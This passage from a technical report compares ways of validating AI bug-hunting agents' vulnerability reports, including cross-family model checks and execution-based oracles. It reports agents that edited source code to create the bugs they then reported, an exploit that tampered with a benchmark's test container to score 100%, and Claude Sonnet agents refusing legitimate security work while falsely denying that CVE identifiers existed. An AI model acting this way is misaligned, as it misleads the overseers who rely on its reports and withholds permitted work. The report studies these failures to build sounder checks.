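The reviewers had assumed that valid-looking padding means the software has recovered the message's real key. This is true for the original message, but when an attacker's altered message has valid-looking padding, the software recovers a wrong key. The message then fails a later integrity check in the same way as one with invalid padding. The attacker can't tell the two cases apart, so there is no padding oracle.

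A separate instance with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the claim. Agarwal doesn't say which model family this instance belonged to. The wording suggests it was another copy of the same model but doesn't establish this, so the case can't count as a success for either same-family or cross-family validation.

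It is also weak evidence for fresh context, because the instance ran a test and the ten reviewers had not. Agarwal credits the test with exposing the flaw and traces part of the failure to a habit from reviewing written standards, where there is often nothing to run. Some of the agents that endorsed the flaw were adversarial reviewers, so telling them to attack the claim was not enough to expose the assumption.

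### Using a larger model of the same family

A larger validator should make fewer errors caused by limited ability, such as losing track of a long path through the code or misreading a difficult specification. It should also be less likely to reject a real bug because it can't follow the attack, the risk that Kim and colleagues' weaker judges illustrated.

Agarwal's cases give mixed evidence on whether a larger model in the same family catches errors that smaller ones miss. During the wolfSSL campaign, three agents on a smaller model read the same specification text and made the same mistake about byte order. An agent on a larger model caught it, but that agent also started from a fresh context and had instructions to attack the claim, so the model's size may not have been the reason. In the OpenSSL campaign, the arbiter on the larger model accepted the false assumption, as did all the other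 agents.

Model size may also affect whether the validator refuses the work. Across about 940 delegated tasks, Agarwal recorded six outright refusals of legitimate security work, all from agents running Claude Sonnet rather than the larger Claude Opus. In two of them, the agent wrongly claimed that CVE identifiers did not exist. A harness has to record a refusal as a missing check, because counting it as a rejection of the finding could discard a real vulnerability.

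### Evidence that misleads the validator

Besides the code and the claim, the harness often gives a validator other material, which may include a description of the architecture or the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured the effect of false analyser output. Their models audited single functions and did not check another agent's reports, so the results apply to validators only by analogy.

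They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection in which each vulnerable function comes with its patched version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese developers carried out 16,572 audits. Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists the checks that protect each sensitive operation and the protections that are missing. They then varied only these notes, across six conditions:

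- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the patch affects
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, which claims that a missing check exists in the vulnerable version
- a false alarm, which claims that a check is missing from the patched version

A model could refute the false notes by reading the function. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line contained only a return statement. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to isolate the effect of the note being false.

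True notes helped very little. Showing all of them changed accuracy by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On 83 vulnerable functions, the detection rate of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat fell from 75% with true notes to 64% with false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, because they led the model to examine the operation, where it found the check that had been wrongly reported missing.

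Accuracy alone can hide this asymmetry, because a false alarm can hardly influence a model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim:

shift from assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

shift from alarms = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

The researchers measured the effect of false assurances on vulnerable functions and of false alarms on patched ones. They developed the measure on four configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean difference between the two shifts was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). False assurances significantly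 lowered detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. One model, kimi-k2.6, responded to neither kind of false note.

The models seem to have looked for a check when a note called it missing, but not when a note called it present. Measured by a word-matching rule that tends to undercount, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could catch most of the errors but often hadn't looked for them. Ability still played some part, since on 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, it refuted every false alarm for 48 functions and every false assurance for only 36.

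Here, a separate task let a model catch errors it had accepted during its own audit, without help from another family. Instructions inside the audit prompt were less reliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording. On other functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside the false note didn't help.

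Liu and Gao then had a separate call check the notes and list the refuted ones for the auditing model. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower detection when the notes were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

In an audit, the hunter's report mostly claims that something is wrong, so the validator may well check it. It is harder to guard against a false claim elsewhere in the validator's context that something is safe. For example, if an architecture description wrongly says that a message comes from a trusted source, the validator may reject a real vulnerability. A harness should therefore have another model call check such safety claims against the code before the validator relies on them.

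The same experiments also suggest a risk in telling a validator to disprove findings. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check true notes, it refuted only 2% of the assurances but 45% of the concerns about missing protection. Such a concern isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and only one model was tested this way. Still, a validator that refutes true concerns this often would discard many real candidates.

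The order in which a model sees the evidence may also matter. On Liu and Gao's development set, true notes measurably helped only when the model audited the function first and reconsidered after seeing them. This approach gained 5 points, but they did not repeat it on their final test set. A harness could similarly ask a validator to assess the code before it reads the hunter's report.

All these functions were short, at most 150 lines in most sets, and the models saw them in isolation. Most configurations also ran with reasoning turned off. A validator that can search a repository and run code has more ways to find out that a note is false.

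### Errors that survive the separation

Separation works best against errors that arose in the hunter's session, such as an early misreading, an invented call path or a reluctance to look for contrary evidence. It is less effective when the two sessions start from similar material. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to act alike even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents started at the same time independently chose the same name for a new branch of a code repository. If many validators receive the same prompt, code and background documents, their agreement may reflect little more than their shared model and inputs.

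Agents with fresh contexts can also make the same mistake if they read the same document. If the architecture description from Cloudflare's reconnaissance stage puts a trust boundary in the wrong place, a hunter and a validator that never see each other's work can both repeat the error. Withholding the hunter's reasoning from the validator doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from the description.

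Missing information has a similar effect. In Agarwal's work on the C++ standard, several agents of one family confirmed a reported defect that was actually a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a changelog between revisions of a proposal. A stricter instruction to disprove the finding would not have supplied that changelog, but a validator with different documents might have found it.

Separating the validator from the hunter is least likely to remove false assumptions that the model brings to every session. The OpenSSL reviewers already included agents with adversarial instructions and one that ran on a larger model. An eleventh reviewer from the same family, with a clean context but no test to run, would probably have made the same assumption about the key.

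## Validating with a model from another family

In cross-family validation, a model from another developer checks the bug-finding model's claim. The OpenSSL reviewers in Agarwal's study may have shared a false assumption because they shared their training. If so, a model from another family might not have made it. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers also give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, so the benefit has to be measured.

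### Where the second model enters

Cloudflare brings in a second model after the first has both hunted for bugs and validated them. It describes the second model as an unbiased third party that stress-tests the first one's assumptions. Cloudflare also reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target, but that result is about finding bugs rather than validating them. It doesn't say how many false positives the second model caught.

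After deduplication, 8,399 findings remained in Cloudflare's pool. The second system set aside 1,154 of them, or 14%, which suggests an upper limit on the number of false positives the second model recognised. Cloudflare describes this group as findings filed against the wrong repository, latent risks and suggestions for extra hardening, so many of them may be real flaws that didn't belong in the urgent queue.

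Microsoft brings in a second model earlier, while agents are still debating a candidate bug. Its *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, an audit system with more than 100 specialised agents and a configurable panel of models. A leading model does the heavy reasoning. Distilled models, which are smaller and trained to imitate larger ones, handle the high-volume debates at lower cost. A separate leading model provides an independent counterpoint.

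In MDASH, auditor agents file candidate bugs, and debater agents then argue for and against the claim that an attacker can reach and exploit each one. The system treats a claim as more credible if a debater can't refute it. It then merges duplicates and tries to trigger each remaining bug.

In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, the company's vice-president of security research, explains the debate. One agent plays the software's developer, who typically replies that the behaviour is documented and intended. Another plays an exploit writer, who argues that the flaw still deserves a fix. If the agents can't agree, the majority view prevails, but MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort on it in later stages. Microsoft doesn't match these roles to particular models, so both sides of a debate may use models from the same AI developer.

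XBOW (2025), a company that builds bug-finding agents, mixes models while searching for vulnerabilities. An agent normally calls the same model at every step, but XBOW's "alloy" switches between models, such as Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, in a single conversation. Each model receives the other's messages as if they were its own. XBOW reasons that a hard challenge may need five good ideas, of which three come easily to Sonnet and two to Gemini, so neither would solve it alone.

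An alloy can help a hunter find more bugs, but it provides little independent checking. If Sonnet misreads a length check early on, the misreading appears in Gemini's context as its own earlier conclusion. An alloy also makes it harder to choose a validator, because Sonnet and Gemini would each be checking work that their own family partly produced. A fully independent validator would have to come from a third developer.

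### MDASH's results

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver that it uses when interviewing security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted vulnerabilities, and Microsoft has never published its code, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 in one run and reported no false positives.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on versions of two Windows components from before it patched a set of known bugs. MDASH found 96% of 28 confirmed cases in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing real vulnerabilities, it scored 88.45%, about five points above the next entry. Microsoft used only generally available models for that benchmark.

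These are strong results, but Microsoft measured them itself and two of the tests were small. At 95% confidence, finding 21 out of 21 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84%, and 27 out of 28 with a rate as low as 82%. The Windows figures also measure only recall, not how many false reports came with the real ones.

No published test isolates the effect of mixing models in MDASH. Such a test would need to compare MDASH with the same pipeline running on a single model. This should be easy to do, because Microsoft says trying a different model takes one configuration change.

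Microsoft explains why single-model systems missed two of the Windows bugs, but its explanations mostly concern features of MDASH other than its use of multiple models. One of the bugs was a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. It involved six source files, and the best evidence for it was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code. Microsoft credits the specialised agents that look for such contrasts and the debate that tests their claims. A pipeline with the same agents and only one model could also compare the six files. Microsoft attributes the results to the harness and describes the model as one input.

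### Song's experiment with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compared same-family and cross-family review. The reviewers had to find errors rather than judge another agent's reports, so the task is closer to finding bugs than to validating them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to handle its context, a gap in recovery from failure and a missing function.

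Song ran 900 review sessions, three per artifact in each of ten conditions. Claude reviewed the artifacts in four of the conditions. The other six used outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that had produced the artifact.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

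For example, a reviewer that reports ten errors, including two of the five planted ones, has a precision of 20%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 27%. Song calculated F1 for each session and averaged the results.

| Reviewer | F1, artifact only | F1, artifact and request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
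| Claude, same session | – | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | – | 21.7% |

Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from Claude's artifact-only review in a new session. GPT-5.4's lead may therefore be due to chance, although the test doesn't show that the two reviewers are equally good.

Claude's scores of 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the same session did not differ significantly either. This weakens Song's earlier finding, cited by Agarwal, that fresh context had a significant advantage. Song tested only one run, whereas the new analysis averages several and excludes a same-session run of doubtful origin, in which 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the same-session reviewer had seen the original request. Fresh context may still help a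 validator, but this experiment is no longer good evidence that it does.

#### Two reviews from one family or two

The difference was clearer when reviews were combined. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

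However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors in the 29 artifacts without a failed session. The mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from adding a stronger reviewer, not from mixing families.

The two families also found many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their successes had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The formula for joint acceptance gives a correlation of about 0.31 for these counts.

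Song also measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two fresh-context Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average, and a fresh-context session and a same-session review by 60%. Claude overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46% and with Gemini Flash by 37%. Which errors a review found therefore depended little on the session and moderately on the model. The overlap between models may be lower partly because they found different numbers of errors.

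#### Code and documents

On code, same-model review scored higher. Claude, reviewing in a fresh context without the original request, had an F1 of 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 42.1% compared with 24.5% for Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each is based on ten artifacts.

Song's tentative explanation is that Claude understood the code better because it had generated it. A hunter's model usually hasn't written the code it audits, so this advantage might not carry over to a security audit.

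The outside reviewers also raised false alarms. Gaps in the reviewers' knowledge caused 187 of their 1,995 false positives, according to a keyword count. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the artifact did not exist. A validator with outdated knowledge could similarly reject a real vulnerability because it doesn't recognise the library function involved.

#### How far the result carries

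Song is the study's only author. The experiment used one model for each level of ability, so it can't separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from that of its family. The raw outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, though none of GPT-5.4's reports mentions the answer files.

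The scoring was also rough. Software matched reports to planted errors by line number and keywords, and a matching line number was enough even if the explanation was wrong. A correct report of an unplanted error counted as a false positive. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, which may have lowered Claude's score.

### The outside critic in Refute-or-Promote

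Agarwal used cross-family validation on real candidates through the Stage D critic, which worked from a short summary of each one. If the critic refuted only part of a claim, the candidate went back to an earlier stage for revision.

The critic rejected about 5 candidates that had survived all the earlier checks. Agarwal gives this as about 3% of all rejections, which understates the critic's contribution because the final stage receives only the candidates that passed the earlier ones. If about 36 candidates survived the whole pipeline, roughly 41 reached the critic, and it rejected about one in eight. This estimate is rough because it relies on the merged counts.

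In the campaign on the file-system library libfuse, the critic was OpenAI's Codex. It found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 38%. It also found three bugs that the Claude agents, including additional ones that Agarwal ran, had missed.

This is the most direct field evidence that a second family catches errors the first lets through. But Agarwal didn't test a new Claude agent with the same short summary at the same point, so some of the benefit may come from a fresh look at the case. Agarwal also doesn't report how many real vulnerabilities the critic rejected.

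### Vulnerabilities that every model finds or misses

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' blind spots overlap on real vulnerabilities. Ten inexpensive models searched for 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model received the vulnerable files but no description of the bug, and made four passes. Another model judged whether a report identified the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

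When the models first wrote a short security briefing about the component, all ten found 21 of the vulnerabilities and all ten missed another 11. Without the briefing, all ten found 22 and missed 16. Eighteen of the 21 that every model found with the briefing were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the C bugs depend on program state built up across many function calls, often outside the files the models received.

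This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of joint failures, because some vulnerabilities seem hard for almost any model. A validator has an easier task than a hunter, since the report describes the suspected bug and its location. It might therefore confirm one of the 11 bugs even though it could not have found that bug itself.

Mixing models helped find slightly more vulnerabilities. Four passes by the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95, while one pass each by the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Repeating passes made a larger difference, as four passes by one model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than a single pass. Mixing could also save money, since twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four passes by GPT-5.6 luna cost $128.

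The comparison doesn't isolate model family, because two of the four leading models came from OpenAI. It also doesn't test validation, because the benchmark contains only known vulnerabilities and nobody checked whether the models' other reports were false. AISLE, a security company, built the benchmark from its own discoveries.

### False positives that families share

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on shared false positives in code. Six models from six developers judged C and C++ functions, many of which came in pairs, one vulnerable and one patched. Among the 1,468 functions that all six models assessed, every model wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones.

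If a hunter running on one of these models had reported the 103 safe functions as vulnerable, a validator running on any of the other five would have confirmed them all, provided it judged them the same way. But the count alone doesn't show that the models' errors were correlated. If half of the 1,468 functions were safe, six independent models that each flagged 72% of the safe ones would all flag about 103 of the same ones by chance.

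To study the causes, Hu and colleagues built VERA, a tool that checks the reasoning behind a verdict. The model fills in a structured record of the relevant variables, the paths through the code, each change of state (such as memory going from allocated to freed) and its conclusion. VERA then uses mostly ordinary software to check the record for contradictions with the code. It found a reasoning error in 98% of the cases where all six models had flagged a safe function. The models also often made the same mistakes on the vulnerable and patched versions of a function, which suggests that they were reacting to how the code looked.

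The models made different kinds of mistakes. VERA found errors about changes of state in 23% of the records from Google's Gemma, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 47% for Alibaba's Qwen. Gemma had the highest rate of errors in identifying paths of the three, at 34%, compared with 18% for Sonnet and 13% for Qwen. Each of the six models reached conclusions that conflicted with its own recorded steps in 50% to 69% of records.

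A Gemma validator might therefore catch some of Sonnet's errors about freed memory, and a Sonnet validator might catch some of Gemma's errors about paths. Hu and colleagues did not test such pairs. Two models can also reach the same wrong verdict for different wrong reasons, and the models' reasoning contained errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. A harness that counts agreement between two families as confirmation should therefore check that both models describe the same cause and path.

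Hu and colleagues also had models from three more developers judge free-form explanations of the verdicts. When these judges assessed an explanation as a whole, they missed 87% of the cases in which VERA had found an error. The judges read prose while VERA read structured records, so the format may explain part of the gap. Still, using a judge from another developer was not enough to expose flawed reasoning.

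### When one strong family is the better choice

A weak validator from another family can give worse results than a strong one from the hunter's own family. In the earlier invented example, two validators whose decisions correlated at 0.6 kept 259 real vulnerabilities and 95 false positives. Suppose the team replaces the second validator, which accepted 90% of real candidates and 20% of false ones, with a model from another family that accepts 70% and 60%. Even if the new validator's decisions are independent of the first's, the pair keeps only 189 real vulnerabilities and 84 false positives. Precision falls from 73% to 69%, and the team loses 70 more real vulnerabilities.

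Song's results are consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request, while Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh context. The cheaper outside model showed no advantage, though neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

There is also evidence from outside security. In a mixture of agents, several different models answer a question and another model merges their answers. Agarwal cites Self-MoA, a 2025 method that instead merges repeated answers from one good model, and that beat the mixture by 6.6%. Adding weaker models can lower the average quality of the answers enough to outweigh the benefit of variety. However, merging answers is a different task from rejecting false reports. A validator that couldn't have written a good report can still be useful, as long as it recognises the hunter's mistakes.

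Using a model from a second family therefore makes the most sense when it is about as capable as the hunter's model on the code being audited. If it is much weaker, the money may be better spent on another fresh session with the stronger model, given different evidence or a different task.

### What to do when the families disagree

Less correlated validators disagree more often, so the team needs a way to settle those cases. The table uses the same 1,000 invented candidates and the original acceptance rates, but both validators now check every candidate. The assumed correlation is 0.6 for two models from the same family and 0.2 for models from different families.

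| Outcome | *r* = 0.6: real / false | *r* = 0.2: real / false |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 259 / 95 | 248 / 50 |
| They disagree | 22 / 90 | 43 / 179 |
| Both reject | 19 / 515 | 8 / 470 |

The less correlated pair disagrees on 222 candidates, compared with about 111 for the more correlated pair. If the harness keeps only candidates that both models accept, it discards all 222, including 43 real vulnerabilities. If it sends disputed candidates to a test or a person instead, the less correlated pair can lose as few as 8 real vulnerabilities, while the more correlated pair loses at least 19.

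MDASH makes good use of this by putting more effort into disputed findings. In a pipeline like Cloudflare's, the second model never receives the candidates that the first one rejected. A team with such a pipeline could also send it a sample of those candidates to find out whether the first validator is rejecting real vulnerabilities.

### Refusals and failures that look like verdicts

A second developer's model has its own safeguards, output formats and outages, and a harness can wrongly record a refusal, an unparseable response or a failed request as a judgment about the bug. For example, if the harness removes only candidates that the validator explicitly refutes, a candidate passes unchecked when the validator refuses to assess it.

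The six refusals Agarwal recorded concerned legitimate tasks such as scoring a bug's severity, running a proof of concept on the researcher's own machines and planning when to disclose it. Agarwal recommends stating in the task that the work is authorised, and passing that statement to every agent that receives part of the task.

Technical failures are less obvious than refusals. Cloudflare found that an error at the model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked as successful, so the harness records an empty run as a completed task. Song had made a similar mistake by scoring 14 failed sessions as reviews that found nothing. Eight of them were Gemini Flash sessions run without the original request. Withholding the request raised Flash's F1 by 3.0 points when the failed sessions were excluded, but by only 0.9 when they were scored as zero. In Hu and colleagues' study,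 Nvidia's Nemotron failed to produce a readable record in about a quarter of its attempts.

The harness should record a technical failure as a missing check, just as it does a refusal, and either retry it or pass the case to another checker. It should also count missing checks by model and bug type, because a validator that refuses mostly when a report contains a working exploit would leave the most serious candidates unchecked.

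### Access, source code and shared ancestry

Because developers restrict access to their strongest security models, a team may have to use a weaker, generally available model from the second family. MDASH's CyberGym score shows that generally available models can perform well inside a good harness, but it gives little evidence of how well they would validate a stronger hunter's reports.

Cloudflare notes that developers who relied on a single model have already seen it become unavailable, and that providers may change a model's settings without releasing a new version. A second family gives a team a fallback if one model becomes unavailable, but a change by either provider can alter how the two validators' errors overlap, so an earlier measurement of their independence may no longer hold.

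Sending source code to a second supplier is another obstacle. The harness can limit what it sends, as Agarwal's did by sending a short summary and entry points, but a validator that can't read the surrounding code may miss the check that makes a candidate harmless. A team could instead use its own computers to run an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has published for others to use. In Simecek and colleagues' tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 of the 95 vulnerabilities, three fewer than the best model. Those tests measured how well models find vulnerabilities, so the team would still need to check how well the model rejects false reports.

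Finally, models from different developers may be related through distillation. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of its mistakes along with its skills. A validator distilled from the hunter's model would then resemble a same-family validator. Microsoft's panel includes distilled models, but its description of the panel doesn't identify the models they were distilled from. A team that wants independence should ask suppliers for this information and, if it gets no clear answer, compare the hunter's and validator's mistakes on its own candidate bugs.

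## Validating by running code

Running the code tests a reported bug against the program's behaviour, while only reading the code yields a judgement, whichever model family the validator comes from. If a hunter reports that a certain file makes a program write outside its memory buffer, the harness can open that file in the program and check whether the write occurs.

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed after reading the source, but that running the program exposed. The bug is in matio, a data-file library that calculates a number *n* from values in a file, reserves memory for *n* pointers of 8 bytes each, and then writes *n* pointers in a loop. Claude Code dismissed it because the reservation and the loop both depend on *n*. But only the reservation multiplies *n* by 8, and the computer calculates that size modulo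 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶¹, the size is 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to zero. The program then reserves no memory, and the loop's first write lands outside the block. The paper's system, also called Veritas, ran the program under Valgrind, a tool that monitors memory access, which recorded an invalid 8-byte write next to a block of size 0.

A single input that triggers a bug shows that the bug exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because a different input might still trigger it.

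### What the run leaves to judgement

Someone must choose the test, the oracle and the attacker model before running the code. The oracle is the rule or program that determines whether the run has confirmed the claim. The attacker model describes who the attacker is and what they can already do. If the model family that reported the bug also makes all three choices, the check can fail to catch that family's misunderstanding.

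Suppose a model reports a bug based on the false assumption that outsiders can send a parser messages of any length. It then writes a test that calls the parser directly with an oversized message and counts any crash as confirmation. The parser crashes, so the bug is marked as confirmed. But in the real program, an earlier check blocks oversized messages, so no attacker can cause the crash.

Letting an agent run commands doesn't prevent false positives. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk about XBOW's methods, Dolan-Gavitt shows a case where an agent seemed to have read a server's password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, the agent had instead read the password file on its own machine.

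*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source audit system that relies on Claude models for much of its judgement. Claude Opus 4 looks for vulnerabilities and then reasons through possible attacks on each one. For the candidates that remain plausible, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a test script and a container to run it in. The container prints a verdict such as "confirmed", "not reproduced" or "inconclusive", so Sonnet effectively writes both the test and the oracle that decides its result. The prompt does restrict the attacker model to a remote attacker with only a browser and no administrator rights. But the system deletes the scripts and containers after each run, so a reviewer who doubts a verdict can't simply rerun the same test.

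Studies disagree about whether model-written oracles tend to be too loose or too strict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of ordinary software testing, of which 38 reported weak or missing assertions and only 11 reported oracles that reject correct behaviour. These counts show how often researchers reported each problem, not how often it occurred. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' *Veritas* (2026), which is unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' paper of the same title, found that model-written checks for agents' work were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A team therefore needs to test its own oracles both on runs that should pass and on runs that should fail.

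### How Cloudflare's agents cheated

Cloudflare found that its agents could produce a working exploit without a real vulnerability. Some edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the bug they had just created. Some tested things that are true by definition, such as whether exec(), a function for executing commands, executes commands. Others built exploits that ran but relied on a meaningless attacker model. Cloudflare doesn't say how often each happened.

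Its countermeasure to the edits is to run every proof of concept against the original code. This works whichever model wrote the exploit. The other problems are harder to catch by running code, because the program does behave as the test describes.

For those, Cloudflare relies on its rule that a hunter must name the attacker and the boundary. The report format puts these fields first, so the hunter has to fill them in before the rest. A hunter can still name the wrong attacker, and in June the validator that checked the answer ran on the same model as the hunter.

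*PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, has a similar safeguard. Its instructions tell the validator not to confirm a finding on a successful proof of concept alone. The candidate must also pass a separate check of whether an attacker can reach the code and whether the behaviour is really wrong.

### A sound check, step by step

The harness starts with a clean copy of the version the hunter audited and adds only the hunter's test. It must not reuse the hunter's working directory, which may contain edited files. The test also has to run the real program. *EviRepair* (2026), which describes agents that repair vulnerabilities, has a reviewer check whether a test runs the current production code or only a standalone imitation. An imitation may contain the hunter's misunderstanding of the program even if nobody has edited the original.

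Ordinary code then confirms that the cited files and functions exist and that the test and the patch parse. These checks take almost no time and remove invented code paths before the harness runs anything. The harness should also check that the test targets the reported bug. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined 102 tests for published vulnerabilities and found that 58 contained a different CVE number from the one on their directory. Some of those 58 did test a different bug.

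Next, the harness runs the test under a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program at compile time and reports accesses outside a buffer or to freed memory. Without a detector, a program can read the wrong memory and keep running with no visible error. The harness should also run a harmless input that uses the same feature. If the oracle reports a vulnerability for that input too, it isn't detecting the claimed bug.

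The harness should keep enough evidence for someone else to repeat the run. *VulValidate* (2026), which runs code to check the labels in vulnerability datasets, requires a replay script, the actual exit codes and complete logs. It also requires evidence that the function being checked ran, since a crash elsewhere in the program would not show whether that function is vulnerable.

A program that the agent can't edit must decide the result. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks yet scored 100% on three coding benchmarks. The benchmarks relied on the output of official tests, which ran in a container that the agent could modify. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the oracle sets a challenge that the agent can meet only by making the target system respond correctly. The oracle then inspects the environment directly.

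A model can still review the evidence afterwards, as long as it can't overrule a failed test. In *ProtoArena* (2026), a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in network protocols, a model reviews only cases that have passed the harness's own measurements. It can reject these cases but can't promote any that failed.

The last step is the regression test, which should fail before the proposed patch and pass after it. A test that crashes for an unrelated reason will usually still crash after the patch, so a change from fail to pass links the failure to the code the patch altered. Cloudflare's harness blocks the patch and alerts a person if the test still fails or other tests begin to fail.

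An exploit script may print "pass" when the attack works, while a regression test prints it when the code is safe, so the label can be misread. *EviRepair*'s reviewer specifically checks for this mistake.

The change from fail to pass doesn't prove that the patch is good, or even that the bug was real. A patch that disables the whole feature would also make the test pass, and at Cloudflare the hunter writes both the test and the first version of the patch. Chen cites the PVBench benchmark, where more than 40% of the patches that passed basic tests failed more rigorous ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what models can do in vulnerability research, found that outsiders had confirmed the best results in finding and validating vulnerabilities, but that claims about checking patches rested mostly on developers' own reports.

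### XBOW's oracles

XBOW uses ordinary code as its oracle because real vulnerabilities are rare. Dolan-Gavitt explains this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The probability that somebody with a positive result has the disease is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%

If a model judged every function in a large codebase this accurately, most of its alarms would still be false. The problem is smaller for a validator, because hunters have already raised the share of real vulnerabilities among the cases it sees. But a validator from the hunter's family may be much less accurate on those cases, as in the earlier example of 10,000 safe functions.

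XBOW's agents supply evidence, and a program that doesn't use an AI model checks it. In a database injection, an application inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. To support a claim of this flaw, the agent has to write two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The checking program replays both and measures how long the replies take.

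If the server normally replies in 0.3 seconds, a working injection produces reply times of about 1.3 and 5.3 seconds. The difference is about 4 seconds whatever the normal reply time. A server that is just slow delays both replies by similar amounts, so the difference stays near zero. The agent can't invent the measurements, but it can adapt the requests to the target, such as by encoding the text in the format the application expects.

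The timing check can still give the wrong result. A sudden slowdown during the second request could look like an injection, so it makes sense to repeat the pair several times in varying order. A feature that lets users choose a delay would pass the check without any injection. A real injection could fail the check if the server times out every request after two seconds.

For other flaws, XBOW plants a canary, a random string stored where an attacker shouldn't be able to reach it. The string is too hard to guess, so an agent that returns it must have reached it. The table shows what XBOW's code checks for several classes of flaw.

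| Claimed flaw | Evidence from the agent | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Database injection | Two requests with different delays | The reply times differ as expected |
| Reading files or running commands on the server | The canary from the server's disk | The string matches |
| Cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser | A web address | Opening it produces the expected message on the target site |
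| Open redirect, where a trusted link leads to an attacker's site | A web address on the target site | The browser ends up on XBOW's test domain |
| Cache poisoning, where an attacker causes a stored error page to reach other users | A request and a field value that causes an error | A later request without that value still gets the error page |

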